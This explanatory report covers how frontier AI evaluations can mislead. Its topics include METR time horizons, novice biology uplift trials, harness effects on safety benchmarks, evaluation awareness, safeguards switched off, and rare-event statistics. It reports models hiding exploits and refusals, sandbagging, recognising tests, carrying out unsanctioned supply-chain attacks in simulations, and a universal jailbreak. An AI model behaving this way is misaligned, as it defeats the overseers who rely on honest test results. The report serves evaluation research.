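Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon (h) of about 12 hours and a slope (b) of about 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.2 hours. With a slope of 1, the same 50% horizon would give an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

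METR's software was meant to find the curve that made the observed results most likely, but until 3 March 2026 it also mistakenly penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds at most tasks in the suite, so a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length and overestimates the model's horizon. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty also tended to shorten weak models' horizons, so it probably made progress look slightly faster than it was.

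The corrected curve is still sensitive to failures on easy tasks. A failure on a task where the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success worsens the fit about as much as ten failures on tasks with a 50% chance, so the fitted curve flattens. METR tested the effect by counting all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones.

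METR also tried fitting other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model had done especially well on a few public research-engineering tasks, but Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on them. METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

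Errors in the human times are another source of uncertainty. The longest times in the suite are probably too long on average, because a task is more likely to end up at the top of the list if someone overestimated how long it takes. METR estimated the effect by adding more error to the times, seeing how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to times without error. This suggested that Opus 4.6's 50% horizon might be 25–40% shorter without these errors, though METR is very unsure of the figure.

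Most of these changes keep the estimate within METR's published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction because of the choice of tasks alone. But several move the estimate in the same direction. With only the private tasks and a correction for errors in the human times, Opus 4.6's horizon is 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half of the 12 hours that METR's standard method gives. If a developer had set a capability threshold at eight hours, only the standard method would put the model above it. The developer should choose the method before seeing the results, and treat the model as possibly over the threshold if reasonable methods give results on both sides of it. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so other teams can check how much a conclusion depends on these choices without running the model again.

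## Tests run by, or on, people without specialist training

A rule for handling cheating or broken tasks only helps if the operator, the person who sets up, runs and checks the evaluation, notices these problems. As more organisations run evaluations, some operators will know little about the field being tested. Some evaluations also use people without training as participants. Researchers give novices a task, let some of them use a model and compare the two groups' results.

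Mistakes by the operator running a test should be treated differently from mistakes by a novice taking part in one. If an operator forgets to connect a tool, that is measurement error, and the team should correct it. If a novice misreads the model's instructions and ruins an experiment, the mistake is part of what the trial measures, because a novice outside the trial might do the same, so a supervisor who stepped in to help would spoil the result.

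### What an untrained operator can miss

If an operator doesn't notice that a tool is broken, the score can be too low. The token count may show the problem, as it did when the models' Python tool was removed in the 2025 joint exercise, and an experienced operator is more likely to check it.

A model may also hide a refusal by answering a dangerous question vaguely or incompletely without saying that it is holding anything back, and an operator who doesn't know the subject will record that the model lacks the ability. This could become more common if developers act on a suggestion in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) that plausible but misleading answers may deter misuse better than refusals, which users recognise and try to get around. If a developer left such a safeguard on during a capability test, only someone who knew the biology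 could tell that the model was withholding something.

When an operator doesn't notice that a model took a shortcut, the score is too high. For example, an operator who couldn't read code would probably have counted the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits as legitimate successes.

A plausible but wrong protocol also raises the score if the person marking it can't see the error. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory found while preparing a small trial. A version of ChatGPT that could handle video and audio often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The volunteers could see the mistake because they were standing at the machine, but a marker who had only the transcript and had never used the machine might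 well have given the model credit.

These errors can raise or lower the score, so a team can't correct for an unskilled operator by adding a fixed safety margin. Training doesn't prevent all of them. In one virology test, Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out a required section of the prompt for the human participants. They also scored refusals as zero when they tested the models alone. The first mistake probably lowered people's scores and the second lowered the models', so comparisons between the two are unreliable. McCaslin and colleagues point out that many teams run dangerous-capability evaluations under intense time pressure, which makes such errors more likely.

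None of the studies discussed here compared the results of specialists and non-specialists running the same AI evaluation. Makers of simple medical tests routinely make this kind of comparison. The individual mistakes show that an operator's skill can matter, but not how much it matters on average.

### How medical testing studies untrained users

Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), American laboratories need a certificate to test human samples. A site such as a doctor's office can get a certificate of waiver instead of meeting the usual laboratory requirements if it runs only simple tests with an insignificant risk of a wrong result. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which tests qualify. Its nonbinding guidance, *Recommendations for Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Waiver Applications* (2020), describes the evidence the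 agency would like to see.

The maker first has to show that the test is simple. It should work on an unprocessed sample, such as blood from a fingertip, and give a result that is easy to read. The user shouldn't need training in troubleshooting, and the quick instructions should be written at no higher than a seventh-grade reading level.

The maker then misuses the test on purpose, in what the FDA calls flex studies. In the FDA's example, the instructions call for three drops of a liquid, and the maker tries every number from one to six. The results are wrong with fewer than two drops or more than five. The maker also stores the kit at the wrong temperatures to find out when it fails. The maker should then design the device to withhold a result after a serious mistake or, if that isn't practical, to warn the user. The FDA does not recommend relying on training alone to prevent harm.

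Finally, untrained people use the test in a study at three or more sites, with one to three untrained operators at each site and at least nine in all. The operators should already work there, have as little training as real users might have, and fit the testing around their other duties. They get the instructions that will come with the product, and nobody may coach them. In the most common design, the researchers split each patient's sample in two. An untrained operator tests one half and a trained operator tests the other, and neither knows the other's result. Some samples should be close to the cutoff between positive and negative, where a small error is most likely to change the result. The more harm a wrong result could do, the closer the two groups' results generally have to be.

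A test with nine operators can easily fail to reveal an uncommon mistake. If one person in ten would make it, the chance that none of the nine does is 0.9⁹ ≈ 39%. Flex studies help because the maker doesn't have to wait for someone to make the mistake.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A cyber range would fail the FDA's first requirement because its operators have to troubleshoot machines, read long transcripts and decide whether a success was genuine. The waiver is for tests designed not to need that kind of judgment.

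Using the trained operator as the standard is also a problem because a model's performance depends partly on the operator's prompts and tools, whereas the amount of glucose in a blood sample doesn't depend on who measures it. A trained and an untrained operator could get similar scores that a better operator would have raised. Their agreement would be reassuring about the procedure but weak evidence of the model's best performance.

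The models being tested also keep changing. A manufacturer can study one blood test and sell it for years, but a new model may cheat or refuse in ways that earlier ones did not. Unlike a blood sample, it may also behave differently if it detects signs that it is being evaluated.

Evaluators have one advantage over medical researchers, because they can copy a transcript exactly. They could give the same runs to specialists and non-specialists and compare the faults each group finds. They could also run their own version of the flex study by disconnecting a tool, cutting the token limit or planting a leaked answer, then checking whether the operator or the software detects the fault. For example, the harness could flag an unusual token count, or withhold the score if a reference task didn't produce its known result. These measures only guard against faults that someone has thought of, so a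 specialist would still need to read some of the transcripts.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they have a model as well as the tools already available to them. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was the largest and longest of its kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, novices used non-pathogenic materials to attempt tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

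The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and to leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone in up to 39 sessions of four hours. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

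The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it. With so few successes, a gap of one person is very weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%). None of these differences was statistically significant across all 153 participants, although the one for growing cells was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

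Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, or from about a quarter below the rate without AI to more than two and a half times that rate. A modest benefit is still the most likely reading, but the evidence is weaker than a preregistered result with the same numbers, because the researchers added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one.

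### Why high written scores can coexist with this result

One of the models available to participants, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on a written test of troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post on the trial by METR (2026). The trial and that test measure different things, so the trial did not prove the test wrong.

To succeed, a novice has to end up with good instructions and carry them out by hand in the time available. If the chances of these two steps are a and h, the success rate is a × h. Suppose h is 0.12 and AI raises a from 0.55 to 0.95. The success rate rises from 6.6% to 11.4%. In this example, the AI has supplied nearly all the knowledge it could, yet a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would usually miss the difference. They calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would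 have taken completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

The trial doesn't confirm the written scores either, because participants could have had the same completion rates with a model that was little help. Some evidence suggests that the instructions themselves were at fault. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and although the AI group asked for materials sooner, its requests were correct about as often as the internet group's. Experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks, using technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

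Later models could change either part of the calculation. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. A newer model that made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences would raise a, and laboratory automation could raise h. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe experiments in which scripts written by an OpenAI model directed a robot that assembled DNA. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with additional tools.

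Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis, which argues that such studies understate the risk because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people assume. The analysis found that current models could accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus. Accurate guidance is evidence about a, but it provides little evidence about h. The trial does give the argument some support, since more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a task the researchers expected to be difficult without a teacher. However, the trial supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and let people do the tasks separately, so someone who completed all three would not necessarily be able to carry out the whole project alone.

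### Other uplift studies

The three studies below differ greatly in what they asked people to do and how long they gave them.

| Study | Participants | Task | Time allowed | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks modelling virus construction | 39 four-hour sessions | 5.2% completed the core sequence | 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | Up to 13 hours for the longest | Over 17% accuracy | About 5% |
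| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 laboratory employees new to bench work | Making bacteria produce a protein | About three days per attempt | 3 of 5 on the first attempt | 1 of 5 |

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and Chan and colleagues repeat the figure. However, the confidence interval is for an odds ratio, and the accuracies are consistent with 4.16 being an odds ratio too. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%, which is roughly three and a half times 5%. This ratio can be compared with Hong and colleagues' 1.4, which is a ratio of success rates.

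Even then, the comparison is loose, and Chan and colleagues advise against comparing estimates across such different tasks. On a computer-based problem, the model can often produce the whole answer, so a participant may add little. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend, in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, testing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Zhang and colleagues included all three conditions in most of their tests. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% alone, but novices using AI scored only 25.3%. The novices had not used the models to their full potential, so the uplift could have been larger if they had been more skilled with AI. Novices with AI did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, by 27.8% to 21.1%. That result is less reliable because a few participants had found the questions online, and the researchers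 ended that part early.

The Los Alamos trial, by Romero-Severson and colleagues, is too small to establish an effect. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, so the results don't show what people could do by themselves. After a second attempt, the reported totals were four successes out of five with AI and three out of five without. The total without AI appears to be a mistake, since the paper describes only one success on each attempt in that group.

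Participants in developers' own trials have often done written work. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found a trial at only one of seven developers, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some using a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic's system card for a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, includes two more trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biology scenarios. The laboratory trials by Hong and colleagues and at Los Alamos used models released by August 2025.

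*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) is a case study of novices who used AI agents in capture-the-flag exercises. The agents seemed to make it easier to get started by providing an overview and some structure. The study was not a controlled trial, so it can't show how much better the novices did than they would have without AI.

### How large a trial has to be

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs roughly

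n = 10.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people in each group. Starting from the 6.6% in Hong and colleagues' trial, detecting a fivefold increase takes about 44 people per group. Detecting a doubling takes about 440, nearly six times as many as the trial had.

Whether the trial was big enough therefore depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. For the core sequence, the 95% interval for the ratio of the groups' completion rates was 0.24 to 2.62. This is good evidence that these models didn't make novices like these five times as likely to finish, but it doesn't rule out that they doubled the rate. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing directly whether an effect lies within limits set in advance, because "no significant difference" is easily mistaken for "no effect".

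Romero-Severson and colleagues take the opposite view of statistical power because they think people and circumstances vary too much for formal hypothesis tests. They want researchers to concentrate on observing how AI helps or misleads. Observing a small trial is a good way to find problems like the imaginary red button. But a developer deciding whether uplift exceeds a threshold needs an estimate of its size, and ten people are too few to provide a useful one.

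Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, that works especially poorly in small trials. If nobody succeeds without AI and at least one person succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that AI has made a new capability possible. But if AI has no effect and everyone has a 5% chance of success, a trial with ten people per group would still have a 24% chance of producing that warning.

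Large trials take months, during which developers may release several new models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier trials. New trials would then be run only as spot checks or when a prediction is worrying. The regression would require results from many trials on comparable tasks, but the trials described here have little in common beyond their use of novices.

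## From the tested configuration to the system in use

A result can go out of date even without a new model. Evaluators usually run their tests before release, on a configuration that few customers will use. Whether the result still holds depends on what has changed since the test.

### What changes, and what each change affects

Some changes affect a system's capability, meaning what it can do at its best. Others affect its behaviour, meaning what it does with the requests it gets. A change can also affect only the score.

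| What changes | What it mainly affects | How |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Capability and behaviour | Further training can add skills or change what the model refuses |
| System prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) | Behaviour | A different goal or role changes the response to the same request |
| Tools and harness | Capability, or only the measurement | Tools let the model do more, but a harness can also change the question the model sees |
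| Safeguards | Behaviour of the whole system | Filters block answers that the model could still produce |
| Language | Capability, behaviour or only the measurement | The model may be less able or less careful in some languages, but translations and judge models may also be worse |
| User population | The behaviour people see | Different people make different requests, with more or less skill |
| Later additions | Capability, behaviour or both | A new tool adds abilities, and a new filter restricts access to them |

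A model's name doesn't always identify the version that evaluators tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with a setting that runs more computation in parallel. This is reasonable for a tendency to refuse, for example, which extra computation may not change much. It is riskier for capability, since more computation often raises scores. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could matter.

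System prompts vary from product to product. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that goals in the system prompt significantly influenced how deceptively GPT-5 behaved. Evaluators who test the model with one neutral prompt can't assume it will behave the same way in a product whose prompt tells it to care about a single goal.

The mix of requests can also change a result when the system stays the same. OpenAI measured how often its models complied with its cyber policy on two sets of difficult requests, one drawn from real users' conversations and one synthetic. On the synthetic requests, GPT-5.5 failed to comply in 2.5% of cases, compared with 2.7% for GPT-5.4. On the real ones, GPT-5.5 failed twice as often as GPT-5.4, in 7.2% of cases compared with 3.6%. A team that had only the synthetic set would have reported a small improvement. OpenAI gives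 no margins of error, and the rates don't show whether GPT-5.5 helped more attackers or turned away more legitimate users.

Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested it in conditions closer to real use. It took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.4, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each. OpenAI acknowledges that traffic changes over time and that the original context is hard to reconstruct. The method also can't show how a whole conversation with GPT-5.5 would have gone, because GPT-5.4 wrote all the earlier replies.

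### A harness that removed the answer options

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether safety scores stay the same when the harness changes. It covers 60,112 scored evaluations of six models on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. The fourth benchmark tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses.

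Each model answered the questions directly and through three harnesses. With ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can call simple tools. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, and the first copy may revise it once. Map-reduce splits the question into smaller ones, sends each to a separate model call (a worker), and combines the workers' replies.

Overall, the models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time without a harness, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce lowered the safe-answer rate by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), which is about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The effects of the other two harnesses were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible.

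These averages conceal large differences between models, especially on sycophancy, where a higher score means that the model agreed with the user less often.

| Model | All benchmarks, no harness (%) | Change with map-reduce (points) | Sycophancy test, no harness (%) | Change with map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | −15.5 | 49.0 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | −15.1 | 34.6 | −4.2 |
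| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | −6.9 | 42.5 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | −6.1 | 32.2 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0 | +0.9 | 11.0 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6 | +0.8 | No data | No data |

On the sycophancy questions, the average change was only 0.4 points, because Llama 4's gain cancelled out Opus 4.6's loss. Anyone who used the average to predict how either model would behave in a map-reduce product would have been badly wrong. (Gemini has no sycophancy data because an older version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had answered those 2,000 questions. Gringras noticed and excluded them.)

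Much of the loss with map-reduce came from how the harness splits questions, which can leave workers without the answer choices. Suppose a question describes two people outside a courtroom and asks which of them is the criminal, with "not enough information" among the choices. The harness might ask a worker only what the passage suggests about each person's guilt. The worker isn't shown the "not enough information" option, so it may name someone. The final call receives the original question and choices, but it also receives the workers' answers.

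Gringras logged the input to each call in the map-reduce harness. Signs of the answer options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in 0 of 150, 3 of 148 and 5 of 125 inputs to the first, second and third workers. Gringras then restored the options to every worker's prompt for 200 questions. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers without a harness, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. For four of the five models in this check, restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in safe answers. For Llama 4 it recovered none, so something else must have caused that model's loss on these questions.

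Response format affected scores even when every call included the whole question. On 220 matched questions, models scored higher with open-ended questions than with multiple choice on sycophancy (by 19.6 points), TruthfulQA (5.7) and BBQ (4.8), but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A program marked the multiple-choice answers and a judge model marked the open-ended ones, so the gaps include any difference between the two scorers. Format also changed which model was least sycophantic, from GPT-5.2 on multiple choice to Opus 4.6 on open-ended questions.

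The 7.3-point loss is therefore partly an effect of the measurement. A company that fed multiple-choice questions into this harness would get worse answers, but most users don't send them, so the loss might not appear in ordinary use.

Behaviour can also change substantially when the average effect is small. With the critic, models' accuracy on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, although the harness kept all the answer options. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the wording of the review instructions. Strong warnings about bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, by 2.3 to 22 points, and most of the loss was on questions the passage answered.

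This is a single-author study, and Gringras built most of the test software with Opus 4.6, one of the models being tested. Excluding Opus, the map-reduce loss is 5.6 points. The ReAct harness had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt, so its negligible effect doesn't conflict with the large capability gains that fuller harnesses have produced. A more important limitation is that the study covers bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy but not hacking or weapons knowledge, so it bears on dangerous capability only by analogy. A harness that splits up a multiple-choice virology question could lose the answer options in the same way, but the study gives no basis for expecting the same 7.3-point loss. Evaluators can check for the problem by reading what each call to the model received.

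### Evaluation awareness

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is in a test. This is a particular problem for tests of behaviour. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share q of its runs and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves at a rate r in the others. Evaluators will observe a rate of

m = (1 − q) × r

and the rate when the model suspects nothing is m / (1 − q). If q is 17%, the true rate is only 1.2 times the observed one. If q is 90%, it is ten times as high, and 100 runs without misbehaviour include only about ten in which the model might have misbehaved. Evaluators can't observe q directly. They can count the runs in which a model mentions a test, but it may suspect one without writing so.

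A model may also look more dangerous in a test than it would be in use if it complies because it thinks nothing is real. In the 2025 joint exercise, an agent told to create a false identity and apply for a social security number did so, and added that people should use such simulations responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English runs in which an agent seemed to know that its environment was simulated.

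UK AISI has tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. A second model simulates the user and the tools' output. An existing open-source version of this setup often produced suspiciously convenient tools and fake-looking output, so the team imitated the tools and message patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

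To check the result, the team collected transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code and ran the same kinds of task through the simulation. It then showed models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which came from a test. The best model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most models did worse than chance. This suggests that models could not reliably distinguish the simulation from real use on ordinary coding tasks.

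The sabotage scenarios were still easy to recognise. When the researchers asked the models to compare them with real transcripts, the models often cited the unusually sensitive, high-stakes situation, which is part of the task and can't be removed by better simulation. Souly and colleagues argue that this matters less if the same tasks also occur in real use, because a model would flag the real task as a possible test too. That is true only if the real task gives no further clues. A model that had worked inside a company for weeks might have much better evidence that its situation was real.

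UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it tested. When they could reason first, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. By the formula above, suspicion at these rates would not change an estimate much. But the models could recognise the scenarios as tests when asked, so they may have suspected a test far more often than they said, which would make the absence of sabotage weaker evidence. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but UK AISI couldn't see its reasoning and left it out of the recognition test. The real transcripts also came from a single organisation's coding work, a narrow sample of deployment.

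Even a reassuring result, such as GPT-5.5's 99.6% in Apollo Research's sandbagging test, is harder to interpret if the model recognized that it was being tested. OpenAI reports moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples that gave the model an incentive to score badly, and in 0% of the control samples, which had no such incentive. Some of the model's reasoning mentioned a "sandbagging/deception eval". The difference between the two groups suggests that the model probably recognized the test from the incentive.

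GPT-5.5's high score is still good evidence of capability, because a model can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks unless it cheats. However, the model's awareness of being tested weakens the inference that it wouldn't sandbag elsewhere. The published figures imply that even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of awareness, the model would still have scored about 99.2% on those samples. So it did not sandbag when it seemed unsuspecting, though it may have had suspicions it didn't express. The concern about sandbagging is realistic, since Apollo Research had earlier found that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities.

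Models may be becoming more aware that they are being tested. Across Apollo's tests, 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples showed moderate or stronger signs of this awareness, compared with 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for one of GPT-5.3 Codex. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol and warns that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks traditional tests before release can't settle whether they have, and that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems. Evaluators who observe models in real work don't have to simulate it, but a model may behave differently if it knows that someone is monitoring it.

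### Safeguards off and safeguards on

UK AISI gives models internet access in its hacking tests and switches off developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour, to find out what a capable attacker could achieve. After one of these tests led to an incident on the real internet in the summer of 2026, Mobile Europe quoted AISI's explanation that such conditions "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public".

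OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how much the difference between the tested configuration and the system in use matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on attacks against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. On the easiest tasks, Astra succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI says the version it released to the public refuses advanced cyber requests, so an ordinary customer who asked for the same attack should get no help.

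Testing a model with its safeguards off shows how much damage someone could do by getting round them, and therefore how strong they need to be, while testing with them on shows how hard they are to get round. Suppose a model completes an attack in 60% of attempts with its safeguards off, and the safeguards stop 95% of attempts. An attacker then succeeds in 3% of attempts and, if attempts are independent, has a 78% chance of at least one success in 50. If the developer bans the account after three attempts, that chance falls to about 9%. But if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, the success rate per attempt returns to 60%. Neither the 60% nor the 95% is enough to judge the product's risk.

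A developer may also offer more than one version of a model. OpenAI gives verified defenders and business customers more permissive cyber access to GPT-5.5 than it gives the public. A test of the public version would understate what one of these customers, or someone who stole their account, could do with the model.

Switching off safeguards also makes it harder to interpret a test of what a model does without being asked. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to TNW, OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, and Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The filters in the public product might have stopped some of these attacks, so the rate for customers could be lower. But filters don't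 remove the model's tendency to attempt attacks, which is a concern if the filters fail.

Another simulation ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, though fewer overall. The two simulations used different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to claim that either model is better behaved in general. A company that plans to use Astra as an agent should test it on tasks like its own, with the permissions and filters it will have in use.

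### Other languages

Developers and evaluators often test in English, though people use models in many languages. In the fraud and data-leak strand of the 2025 joint exercise, Seah and colleagues tested two models on 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. Human annotators passed about 33% to 57% of Model A's runs, depending on the language, and 14% to 35% of Model B's. Results in English were marginally better on average, though only with Model A. There was no consistent pattern across types of risk.

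With 156 tasks, a model that is equally safe in all nine languages would typically still show a spread of about 10 to 12 points by chance. The observed ranges are roughly twice that, so something other than chance probably contributed. The models may be less safe in some languages, but differences between annotators could also account for part of the spread. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the code of the matching tool, which made the tool fail. Under the exercise's pass criteria, a translation error like this could look like unsafe behaviour.

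Judge models make comparisons across languages even harder. Their judgments differed from people's most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and one judge supports only English, according to its developer. A team that relied on that judge could mistake its weakness in Telugu for a difference in the tested model. Bilingual annotators could help by grading transcripts in both languages to the same standard.

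The exercise ran each combination of model and language once and covered only fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its results are a reason not to assume that an English safety result carries over to other languages, but they give no correction that another team could apply. They also provide no evidence on whether a model's hacking or biological skills vary with language.

### Changes after the test

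Developers often change safeguards because a test has found a weakness. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. However, a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked. The jailbreak is therefore evidence about safeguards that OpenAI has since changed.

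OpenAI also reports that the safeguards it launched blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from separate outside testing campaigns. This is weaker evidence about new attacks than about those known ones, because a developer can block a particular attack without fixing the weakness behind it. Retesting should therefore include testers who know what the new safeguards are and search for new ways around them.

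Safeguards keep changing after release. OpenAI's thresholds for restricting an account differ between its products, and the company expects them to change. An earlier test result can therefore come to overstate or understate how well the safeguards work, as filters become stricter or looser and attackers learn to get around them.

A new tool or a better harness can make an old low capability score out of date, but an old high score is still a warning. Before relying on an old low score, a team should rerun at least the tasks the new tool or harness is most likely to help with, starting with those the model narrowly failed.

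## What a test can say about rare events

Rerunning a few tasks will reveal a large change in a system, but probably not a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses. More test runs make such a failure easier to find. When evaluators screen many systems or users and few of them are dangerous, most of the alarms may be false. More runs don't solve this problem, because the share of alarms that are false depends on how common dangerous cases are among those screened.

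### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose a model does something harmful with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs in a row pass without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

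p ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no failures in n runs, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n, so 300 clean runs give a bound of about 1%. If the rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of teams running this test would see 300 clean runs. The bound is not an estimate of the rate, which could be zero. The rule assumes that the scorer catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 2%.

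Even if a test shows that an event's probability is below 1%, the event could still happen many times in a widely used product. An event with probability 1 in 100,000 has a chance of 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1% of appearing in 1,000 test runs, yet we should expect it about 10 times in a million uses. A team would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even very large tests can miss rarer events. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million simulated ones. By the same calculation as above, its chance of appearing is about 10%.

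### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try more than once. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, it takes about 3/0.05 = 60 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success, which is the rule of three in reverse. By the same rule, 300 runs without a success don't rule out a success rate of 1%, and at that rate someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test with no successes is therefore weak evidence that an attacker who can make as many attempts as the evaluators did will fail.

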